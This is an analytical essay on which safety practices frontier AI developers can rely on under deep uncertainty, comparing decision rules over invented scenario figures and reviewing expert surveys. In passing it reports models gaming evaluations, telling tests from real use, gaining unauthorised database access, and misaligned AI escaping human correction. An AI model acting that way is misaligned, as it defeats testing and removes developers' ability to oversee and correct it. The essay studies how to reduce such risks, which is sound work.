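# Robustly Good Practices for Frontier AI Developers: Which Ones Reduce Catastrophic Risk, and How to Tell

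## The decision facing AI developers and the ways advanced AI could arrive

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Leading examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are all openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Such systems could greatly speed up medicine and science. They also carry catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

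Frontier AI developers must decide now how closely to guard their models, what to test for, what to tell the public and when to hold a model back. They don't know how fast the technology will advance, who else will have it or how hard it will be to make safe. A practice that helps in one future may do nothing or even cause harm in another. This is why it makes sense to look for robustly good practices, which a developer can expect to reduce catastrophic risk in most plausible futures, with acceptable drawbacks, and to do serious harm in none.

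The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society open to serious harm. AI developers face the same dilemma, except that they hold much of the evidence and are building the technology.

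### How a company makes a frontier model

Staff and contractors first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean and filter it. Even at this stage, a company can lower risk by removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths are numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Using evidence from 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Once the run ends, the weights are worth stealing, even if the company never sells access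 to the model.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers reward outputs that people prefer, or answers that a program can check, and penalise the rest. This gives a company much of its influence over a model's conduct, but it can also teach the wrong behaviour, because training reinforces whatever the grader approves, which may differ from what the developer intended. Developers alternate training with testing. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

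Developers often use a model within the company before releasing it to the public, and sometimes instead of releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Developers use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. A model with the wrong goals could do damage there because it would be working on the systems that produce its successors. The few people directing an internally deployed model would also have abilities that nobody else has. Outsiders would know little about either problem.

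At release, the company chooses how much control to keep over the model. If it sells access through a website or programming interface, it can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. Even if the company only sells access, others can copy some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Monitoring after release may catch problems that testing missed. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that any one failure does less harm.

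### Four routes to catastrophe

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the dangers into four kinds. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that sees a high likelihood of catastrophe on the present course, but much less pessimistic readers can use the same classification.

- **Misuse:** malicious or careless people use AI to cause mass harm, for example by developing a biological weapon.
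- **Misaligned AI:** a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and people lose the ability to correct or stop it.
- **Conflict:** rivalry over AI, or weapons that AI makes possible, leads to war between great powers.
- **Seizure of power:** a small group uses AI to gain control that nobody can later reverse. Barnett and Scher have in mind mainly a stable, global authoritarian regime, but the group could also be the leadership of an AI company.

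### What models can do now

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that one agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a competition. Models have improved since then. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes striking advances over the past year in areas from mathematics to coding, and notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. But agents have done less well at open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced in initial tests.

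### The main unknowns

The most familiar unknown is how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues present four paths to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which judged all of them plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Results from 2026 rule out a stall at 2025 levels, though progress could still flatten later. Acceleration depends largely on whether AI can automate AI research. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%.

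It is also unclear how many companies will stay at the frontier. The cost of training favours a few rich ones, but better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of two to six each year. The computing power needed to match a particular model would therefore fall a hundredfold in about six and a half years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one. A developer that trains a dangerous model today can't tell which of those periods will pass before much smaller organisations can train one like it.

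Governments might do little more than require disclosure, or they might take over AI development. Singer and colleagues analyse California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify their claims. Barnett and Scher doubt that any light regulation can last once AI matters greatly to armies and economies.

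Developers decide whether to publish their model weights, but weights can also spread through theft. Barnett and Scher expect that, on the current course, rivals of the United States will steal advanced models before companies can build defences that hold against a state. Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on keeping them scarce.

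It is also uncertain how difficult alignment will be, meaning the task of getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intend. Barnett and Scher think it is hard and may take decades, but concede that nobody knows exactly how hard. Ordinary training and testing could turn out to be nearly enough. This uncertainty is hard to resolve because a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test would look, to its developer, much like a safe one.

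### Four scenarios

In the **fast scenario**, AI automates AI research inside one or a few companies, and capabilities increase greatly within months. Each generation of models helps build the next, so the best internal model becomes far more capable than any public one, and public release is no longer a useful point at which to evaluate models. If alignment is hard, a flaw can pass from one generation to the next before staff find it. The main concern if alignment is easy is how the people directing the models might use them.

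In the **gradual scenario**, many comparable developers improve their AI steadily, and its effects spread as fast as people adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. In medicine, for example, Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. If alignment is hard, it is more manageable in this scenario because people can learn from small failures, although a careful company may lose business to a careless one. If alignment is easy, the main remaining risks are misuse and a slower build-up of power in the hands of AI's owners.

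In the **state-directed scenario**, one or more governments take control of the leading AI projects. A company's safety policy then applies only as far as the government in charge allows. If alignment is easy, the first government to build advanced AI could impose its will on the others, which gives them a motive to attack before that happens. If alignment is hard, the race leaves little time to discover that it is.

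In the **diffused scenario**, very capable models spread widely, including to careless or hostile actors. Even if alignment is easy, that helps little, because a model that reliably follows its user will also follow a terrorist. If it is hard, every holder of a dangerous model has to control it, and the overall risk may depend on the least careful of them.

One of these scenarios can lead to another. A sudden advance inside one company might prompt a government takeover, and a theft from the government project might then spread the model around the world.

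Barnett and Scher divide the future differently, by how governments respond. In their *Light-Touch* scenario private companies carry on with little intervention. In *US National Project* the American government races to build advanced AI and dominate the field. *Threat of Sabotage* has great powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival projects, and in *Off Switch and Halt* they agree to build the means of stopping dangerous development and eventually use them. The two authors rate the risk in each:

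| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US National Project is one form of the state-directed scenario. Light-Touch could include the fast, gradual or diffused scenario, each of which a developer would need to prepare for very differently. A halt has no counterpart among the four because no single company can bring one about, though companies can make it easier or harder for governments to do so. Threat of Sabotage adds a point the other classifications miss, which is that a developer's own security helps determine which scenario it faces. Threat of Sabotage works only if security at AI projects is good enough to keep out terrorists but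 poor enough to let rival states look in and interfere.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, based on general descriptions of each scenario. The two favour a halt and assume that alignment is hard. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would lower the ratings for loss of control but could leave those for war and a lasting bad regime unchanged.

### How far informed people disagree

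Forecasts from late 2026 don't settle which scenario to expect. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His range earlier in the year was three to five years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), though other outlets give different figures.

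Other forecasters expect AGI decades later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article on how to score such predictions, describes a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. It was forecasting AI that beats experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, whereas Hassabis's definition doesn't include cost. This difference may explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain more than twenty years. A developer that plans around Hassabis's dates has until 2028 or 2029 to put protections in place, over twenty years less than the panel's median would allow.

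Recent progress gives some support to the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to discount the panel's forecast of 2050 somewhat, but a weaker reason to trust any particular date for AGI, since 18 months is a short record and most of the progress was on narrower tasks.

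Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they argue that the speed of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They and Hassabis could both be right, since AGI might arrive in 2028 and then take decades to spread through hospitals, courts and factories.

The two views disagree about AI research itself. A company can automate its own laboratory without a regulator's approval or customers' cooperation, so most of the bottlenecks that slow medicine don't apply there. Other bottlenecks might, because large experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is, and research involves unclear goals and results that are hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones,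 and the rejected papers are their early evidence for it. They still take the prospect of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

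## What makes a practice robustly good

In 2021, people who studied AI risk mostly did not agree on which measures would reduce it, which made disagreement about the future matter more. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led grantmaking on AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. An intermediate goal is one, such as tighter regulation, that people pursue because they expect it to lead to a better outcome from AI.) The veterans disagreed on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and Muehlhauser thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier.

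That was one funder's impression five years ago, and it concerned AI governance in general more than practices inside a company. Muehlhauser also made exceptions for a few goals he thought were clearly worth pursuing, including particular lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe and secure. A developer looking for robustly good practices needs to know what makes a measure one of these exceptions.

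### Doubt about whether a measure helps at all

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), also by Muehlhauser, identifies the underlying problem as sign uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an action does good or harm rather than about how much good it does. Stricter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase the risk by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. Speeding up AI might make politics more cooperative through faster economic growth, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards.

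Muehlhauser shows how much this matters with a hypothetical grant of $1 million. Suppose it has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units.

Now suppose that the chance of achieving nothing is only 40%, and that the remaining 20% is a chance of doing 100 units of harm:

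(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units.

The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected benefit is half as large, so each unit of benefit now costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. A funder with a minimum standard for benefit per dollar might reject it on that basis. The added chance of harm reduces the expected benefit as much as cutting the chance of success from 40% to 20% would. Muehlhauser concludes that a funder who makes risky bets can tolerate more bets that achieve nothing than bets that backfire.

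However, the calculation requires a probability of harm, and an AI developer's advisers may have no way to agree on one.

### Four decision rules

People who plan reservoirs and flood defences have the same difficulty, since their decisions depend on the climate and economy many decades ahead. They use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes or on how actions lead to them. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares the rules planners use in such cases. The rules differ in what they measure, which scenarios they consider and how they combine the results.

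Four of these rules are useful here. Let v(a, s) be the amount by which practice a reduces catastrophic risk in scenario s, which is negative if the practice increases the risk. Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s, and let best(s) be the highest v(a, s) among the available practices.

| Rule | Score for practice a | Choose the practice with |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | sum over all s of p(s) × v(a, s) | the highest score |
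| Maximin | lowest v(a, s) in any scenario | the highest score |
| Minimax regret | largest value of best(s) − v(a, s) in any scenario | the lowest score |
| Good enough in most scenarios | share of scenarios in which v(a, s) is at least t | the highest score |

Calculating expected value requires probabilities. Someone with no basis for estimating them can treat every scenario as equally likely, an approach that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Maximin ignores probabilities and compares practices only by their worst possible outcomes.

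Regret is how much worse an action does than the best action available in the scenario that occurs. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. It therefore protects against missing a large opportunity as well as against a large loss, and it can favour a gamble. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) gives an example with three actions and three possible states of the world. The first action pays $10, $10 or $2, depending on the state, the second pays $1, $30 or $1, and the third pays $4, $18 or $7. Their largest regrets are $20, $9 and $12, so the rule favours the second action, even though it pays only $1 in two of the three states.

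Bonanno also points out that people who never learn which state occurred may not know that they could have done better. If only known shortfalls count, the choice in the example changes to the action that pays $10, $10 or $2. This would be a poor way to judge AI developers, because a company with weak security might never discover a theft. Regret here means the actual shortfall, whether or not anyone knows about it.

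The "good enough" rule requires a threshold, t. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this approach robust satisficing. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Robust Decision Making, a computer-aided planning method developed at the research organisation RAND, is based on the same idea.

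### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They show how many points of catastrophic risk a practice would remove in each of the four scenarios, compared with doing nothing. Negative figures mean added risk.

| Practice (invented figures) | Fast | Gradual | State-directed | Diffused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Incident reports | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Unilateral pause | 6 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
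| Open release of weights | −8 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

Weight security, which means protecting model weights from theft, gets its highest figure in the fast scenario, where a stolen model could be far ahead of any other. It gets its lowest in the diffused scenario, where many people already have something similar. The pause is valuable if the company that stops is the one about to automate AI research, and harmful if less careful developers carry on. These reasons explain the pattern but don't show that the figures are right.

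Applying the four rules, with equal odds for expected value and a threshold of two points for "good enough", gives the following scores.

| Practice | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret | Scenarios worth at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 4.25 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Incident reports | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Unilateral pause | −0.5 | −5 | 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Open release of weights | −1.75 | −8 | 16 | 1 of 4 |

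Security ranks first under both expected value and minimax regret. It is the best practice or close to it in all four scenarios, with regrets of 0, 1, 0 and 2, while incident reports have regrets of 5, 0, 3 and 0. Reports rank first under maximin, because even their worst result removes two points. They also rank first under the "good enough" rule, but only because of where the threshold is set. Security and reports would each pass in three scenarios with a threshold of three, and with a threshold of five, security would pass in two and reports in none.

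All four rules necessarily rank security above the pause, because security does better in every scenario. McPhail and colleagues note that the choice of rule affects a ranking only when the order of the options changes between scenarios. This is a reason to check whether one option does better in every scenario before arguing about rules.

Whether the pause is better than nothing depends on the probability of the fast scenario. If that probability is p and the other three scenarios share the rest equally, the pause has an expected value of

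6p + (1 − p)/3 × (−1 − 2 − 5) = 6p − 8(1 − p)/3.

The pause's expected value is positive only if p, the probability of the fast scenario, is greater than 8/26, or about 31%. Two people who put that probability at 20% and 45% would disagree about whether the pause helps, even if they agreed on what it would do in each scenario. They would still agree about security and incident reports, whose expected value is positive for any p.

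### What regret leaves out

The regret scores assume that the developer can choose only one practice, but it can protect its weights and also report incidents. If it decides on each practice separately, it only has to compare adopting the practice with not adopting it. The largest regret from pausing is then 5, in the diffused scenario, and the largest regret from not pausing is 6, in the fast scenario. Under minimax regret, the developer should now pause, even though the pause's payoffs are the same as before and its expected value is negative when the scenarios are equally likely.

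*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) objects to regret for this sort of reason, comparing the choice between policies to an election. Suppose 60% of voters prefer some mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, while 40% want a tax alone. If two versions of the mixture are on the ballot, they may split the majority and let the tax win. Similarly, adding an option to a list can change which of the existing options has the lowest regret. Suppose the developer in the example could also fund outside defences against misuse, worth ten points in the diffused scenario and nothing elsewhere. The largest regret rises to 9 for security and 7 for reports, and is 8 for the new option. The rule therefore switches from security to reports, even though the only change was adding an option that it doesn't select.

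A fixed threshold avoids this, because whether a practice removes two points of risk doesn't depend on what else is available. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, although no policy would then have involved any regret.

This supports judging practices by fixed standards, as in the definition of a robustly good practice. In the worked example, security and incident reports meet that definition. The pause fails because it helps in only one scenario, and open release fails because it helps in only two and does great harm in another. The definition doesn't cover how to divide money and staff among practices that pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing could be a necessary condition for a good choice, with other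 considerations deciding between the options that meet it. Expected value is a natural consideration to use for this.

### Criteria for an AI developer

Nobody has reliable numbers for the table, so a developer needs to judge a practice by features it can check without them. Six such features follow from the reasoning so far and from the developer's limited control over its rivals.

The most important criterion is *the right sign across scenarios*, meaning that a practice helps rather than harms in each one. People who want to do good effectively often assume that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the reasons for believing this also suggest that the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than merely ineffective ones. If so, even unlikely harms matter. In Muehlhauser's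 example, a 4% chance of losing 1,000 units would cancel out a 40% chance of gaining 100. But a slight loss in one scenario needn't rule a practice out, since almost anything a company does uses up some time that it could have spent on safety.

*Bounded cost* matters because a practice has drawbacks in every scenario, including those where it brings little benefit. These include expense, slower research and a weaker position against less careful rivals. Suppose the table had left these out for weight security, and they added two points of risk in every scenario. Security's values would fall from 8, 3, 5 and 1 to 6, 1, 3 and −1. Two points are small beside the benefit in the fast scenario, but they would make security harmful in the diffused one. A developer may not be able to estimate the drawbacks exactly, but it should at least know the most it could lose.

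*Reversibility* is valuable because a developer will learn more about which scenario it is in. In an experiment on airport planning, Kwakkel and colleagues found that an adaptable plan did better than a fixed one when they considered a wide range of future demand, but worse when the range was narrow. In the worked example, if the company could recognise that pausing was a mistake in time to avoid half the harm, the pause's values would be 6, −0.5, −1 and −2.5, and its expected value at equal odds would rise from −0.5 to 0.5. A company that has published its weights cannot reverse that decision. However, reversibility can also make a promise less reliable to outsiders, because the company can easily abandon it. A developer should therefore want to be able to correct mistakes without making it easy to drop a practice when it becomes inconvenient.

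A practice should also have *value when adopted alone*, since no developer can make its rivals follow. It meets this test if it lowers overall risk even when every other developer carries on as before. Some practices that would be excellent in a treaty fail because they help only when nearly every developer takes part. Other practices do some good with a single adopter and more as other developers join.

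Companies under commercial pressure often carry out policies incompletely, so it helps if a practice has *value when done half-heartedly*. Half the effort sometimes achieves about half the benefit, but it can also achieve nothing, or do harm by making people overconfident. A partial solution is what engineers call defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure is disastrous. In a note to the 2021 post, Muehlhauser traces the idea from military strategy to nuclear reactors, aviation and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. He also lists 17 possible layers for AI projects, ranging from secure hardware for model weights to whistleblowing policies and automatic fail-safes. If three independent layers each stop half of all attacks, one attack in eight gets through. If one of those layers works only half as well, about one in five does. But this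 calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and a company in a hurry may neglect them all at once.

Finally, a practice should give *no large boost to racing*. It could make one company's models safer and still increase overall risk if it gave rivals a useful capability or persuaded them to hurry. A complete estimate of a practice's effects would already include this, so strictly speaking it belongs under the "right sign" criterion. It needs a separate check because the harm comes from other people's reactions, which a company's own tests can't measure. Only a large boost should count against a practice, because almost anything that makes AI more trustworthy also makes it more attractive to customers and investors. Ruling out any encouragement to competitors would exclude most safety work.

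The right sign is close to a requirement, but the other criteria are matters of degree and can compensate for each other. An irreversible practice might still be a good choice if it requires few resources and there is hardly any way for it to do harm.

### Whether robustness is too timid

A practice can meet all six criteria and still achieve very little. In the worked example, incident reports rank above security under maximin, even though security removes about 40% more risk on average. If Kokotajlo and Oprea's description of the best interventions is right, a developer that adopts only safe, modest practices could miss most of the good it could do.

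Suppose the developer could also fund a research programme worth 20 points in the fast scenario and nothing in the other three. At equal odds, its expected value is 5, compared with 4.25 for security. It would also rank first under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 5, while security's would rise to 12. Incident reports would still rank first under maximin and under the "good enough" rule with a threshold of two points. The objection is therefore a good one against maximin and the "good enough" rule, but much weaker against comparing practices across scenarios in general.

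The definition of a robustly good practice excludes the research programme, because the programme helps in only one scenario out of four. That would be a bad reason to reject it. Muehlhauser distinguishes between bets that fail and bets that backfire, and the programme might fail but can't backfire, because the only harm it can do is use up resources. A developer can adopt the robustly good practices first, then judge harmless long shots by their expected value. If the two compete for the same budget, the developer should sometimes fund the long shot instead.

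A harder problem is that robustly good practices may not be enough. If the fast scenario carried 50 points of risk, security and incident reports would together remove at most 11. Someone who thought that scenario likely could reasonably favour a measure that does harm in other scenarios. Calling a practice robustly good means that people with very different expectations can support it, even if some of them think much more is necessary.

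### Whether the choice of scenarios rigs the result

Whoever lists the scenarios can change the answer without learning anything new. Suppose an analyst splits the fast scenario in two, according to whether alignment is easy or hard, and gives all five resulting scenarios equal odds. If a pause has the same effects in both versions, its expected value goes from −0.5 to 0.8. Splitting the diffused scenario instead gives −1.4.

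Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), illustrates it with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. Equal odds give the book a 50% chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if they are all the colours a cover might have. Counting the scenarios in which a practice is good enough doesn't avoid the difficulty. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that counting tacitly assumes the scenarios are equally probable, and they find this objection hard to answer when exactly one of the scenarios will come true.

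Evidence from water planning is mixed on whether the choice of scenarios changes how policies rank. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, used a model of a town that pollutes a lake and must weigh its economy against the health of the water over 100 years. When they scored the same policies under different sets of scenarios, the choice of set greatly changed how robust each policy appeared but had relatively little influence on the ranking. But *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examines a reservoir in Tanzania and finds that the best designs differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios. The airport experiment is even less reassuring, because the range of demand determined which plan won.

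Relying heavily on the lake result for AI would be unwise. The lake model has five uncertain quantities with known ranges, and every set of scenarios is a different sample from those ranges. The fast and diffused scenarios for AI differ in who holds the technology and what can go wrong, and they have no agreed range to sample from.

A better protection is to find the scenario probabilities at which the answer changes. In the worked example, the pause becomes worthwhile once the probability of the fast scenario exceeds 31%. Incident reports have a higher expected value than security only if the probability of the diffused scenario exceeds about 54%, with the remaining probability split equally among the other scenarios. Readers can compare these thresholds with their own beliefs, however the analyst divided the future into scenarios. It also helps to let critics of a practice add the scenario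 in which they expect it to do the most harm. A practice that still does well with that scenario included has passed a harder test than one that does well only in its supporters' scenarios.

No procedure covers futures nobody has imagined. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that options with satisfactory results in every known scenario are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but are unsure whether to endorse it. The argument is plausible for practices that leave a developer able to change course. It is less plausible for a practice that does well in the known scenarios only because it closely fits the dangers in them.

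### Whether anyone can know the long-run effects

The most general objection is that every action has effects far into the future, and these may matter more than the effects a developer can foresee. Greaves divides this worry into two kinds.

Simple cluelessness arises even with trivial acts. Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes the timing of many people's days, which affects which children they conceive and so the course of later history. One of those children might become a dictator. But there is no reason to think that helping makes a future dictator more or less likely than not helping, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, though not in fact. Greaves concludes that people can ignore them when deciding.

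Complex cluelessness is more serious. It occurs when we have some reasons to think that one action has better long-run effects, other reasons to think that the alternative does, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of charities that distribute bednets to prevent malaria. There is good evidence that the nets save children's lives, but saving those lives also affects population size for generations, and there are reasonable arguments for and against a larger population. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no justification for treating the odds as equal and letting the effects cancel.

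Much of the disagreement that Muehlhauser described has this form, and the case for weight security might too. Protecting weights keeps them from terrorists, but in some futures it could also help a small group keep exclusive control of a powerful system. Being unsure which effect is larger doesn't mean the two cancel out.

Greaves explores representing such a state of mind with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Cluelessness then means that the best action depends on which estimate in the set is used. Suppose a developer accepts any probability for the fast scenario between 20% and 45%, with the rest shared equally among the other scenarios. The expected value of the pause in the worked example then runs from about −0.9 to 1.2, so pausing is better than doing nothing on some estimates and worse on others. For security the range is 4 to 5.25, so it is better than doing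 nothing on every estimate. A practice is robustly good if it passes this test. The objection is that no practice passes once people include the long-run effects.

Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), replies that the objection loses force as soon as people have even a slight idea about some of the major consequences. Cowen adds that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even if estimates of the long run are extremely uncertain. Preventing mass death is about as large as a short-run benefit can be. Friederich, in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, reports that Greaves instead suggests choosing interventions that aim at the long term from the start. Reducing catastrophic risk fits that description too, since a lasting loss of human control would shape everything afterwards.

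Neither reply settles the matter in theory. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* concludes that philosophers lack a compelling decision theory that would give serious weight to the long term, account for how deep the uncertainty is, and still support the usual conclusions about which causes deserve priority. A developer that wanted to do what is best for all of future history could not ignore this problem.

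The objection is less damaging for a developer that aims only to reduce catastrophic risk over the coming decades. It can judge whether its security policy makes a disastrous theft less likely without knowing how the policy will affect the 23rd century. But the same difficulty arises within those decades whenever a practice works through a long chain of other people's decisions. Blocking an intruder directly reduces the risk of theft, whereas a statement meant to influence public opinion, then legislation and finally the behaviour of foreign rivals could go wrong at each step. Other things being equal, a practice has a better claim to be robustly good if there are few steps between the action and the reduction in risk.

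## How candidate practices are found and tested

In 2023, researchers listed 50 practices for safer AI development, and the experts they consulted suggested another 50. A developer can't adopt them all at once, so it needs evidence about which ones would reduce catastrophic risk.

### Asking experts

The list of 50 comes from the best-known survey on the subject, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They invited 92 experts and received 51 replies, 25 of them from people at leading AI companies. Respondents rated each statement about what companies trying to build AGI should do from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

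On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had the support of 98%, including tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before deployment and audits of models by third parties. These are the average ratings for some of the 50:

| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 |
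| Report safety incidents | 1.7 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Build up to military-grade information security | 1.4 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

Notifying other companies was the only practice without majority support. About 42% of respondents agreed with it, 13% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Avoiding capability jumps, which means not deploying a model far more capable than any existing one, drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%.

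In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Risk assessments before deployment (70% to 86%) and third-party audits (62% to 87%) came close. Support was lower for halting development or deployment when a model crosses risk limits set by a third party (51% to 78%).

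Open Philanthropy commissioned a third survey in response to the lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser had described. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports that 107 of the 229 people contacted in late 2022 replied. The survey asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. Asking about funding is better than asking whether companies should do something, because people can approve of a goal and still not want to spend money on it. The results come with conditions on sharing, which limits their use in public debate.

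### Why near-universal agreement is weak evidence

Muehlhauser found very little consensus in 2021, but Schuett and colleagues found a great deal two years later, partly because they asked about different things. People agree more easily that a company should test its models than that AI progress should slow down. But the design of the surveys probably accounts for much of the agreement.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised support. Two people might both support third-party audits while one imagines a week of access through a website and the other months of access to the weights. Respondents gave 2,285 ratings, about 45 each, and took a median of 11 minutes over the whole survey, or roughly 15 seconds per rating. Support was also lower for specific ways of deploying a model. Releasing models in stages scored 1.3, compared with 1.8 for safety restrictions in general.

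Schuett and colleagues call the broad agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can take a widely supported practice and make it concrete. This is a reasonable way to list candidate practices, but it doesn't show that any particular version of a practice works. A weak audit, for example, could even do harm by giving people false confidence.

Another problem is that a respondent could support all 50 practices without saying which to drop if money or time ran short. Uuk and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking each expert to pick the best combination of ten measures from the 27. If everyone had picked at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% (10/27) of the combinations. Third-party audits appeared in almost two-thirds, which is good evidence that experts prefer them to most of the alternatives. Uuk and colleagues also stress that their three leading measures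 each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations, but 40% is only slightly higher than chance.

Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This helps isolate how good a measure is in principle, but it means the survey could not test whether a measure has value when only one developer adopts it or when a company implements it half-heartedly, which are two of the criteria for a robustly good practice. Several respondents warned anyway that the value of a risk assessment depends heavily on who conducts it, and that a company's own assessors have an interest in approving deployment.

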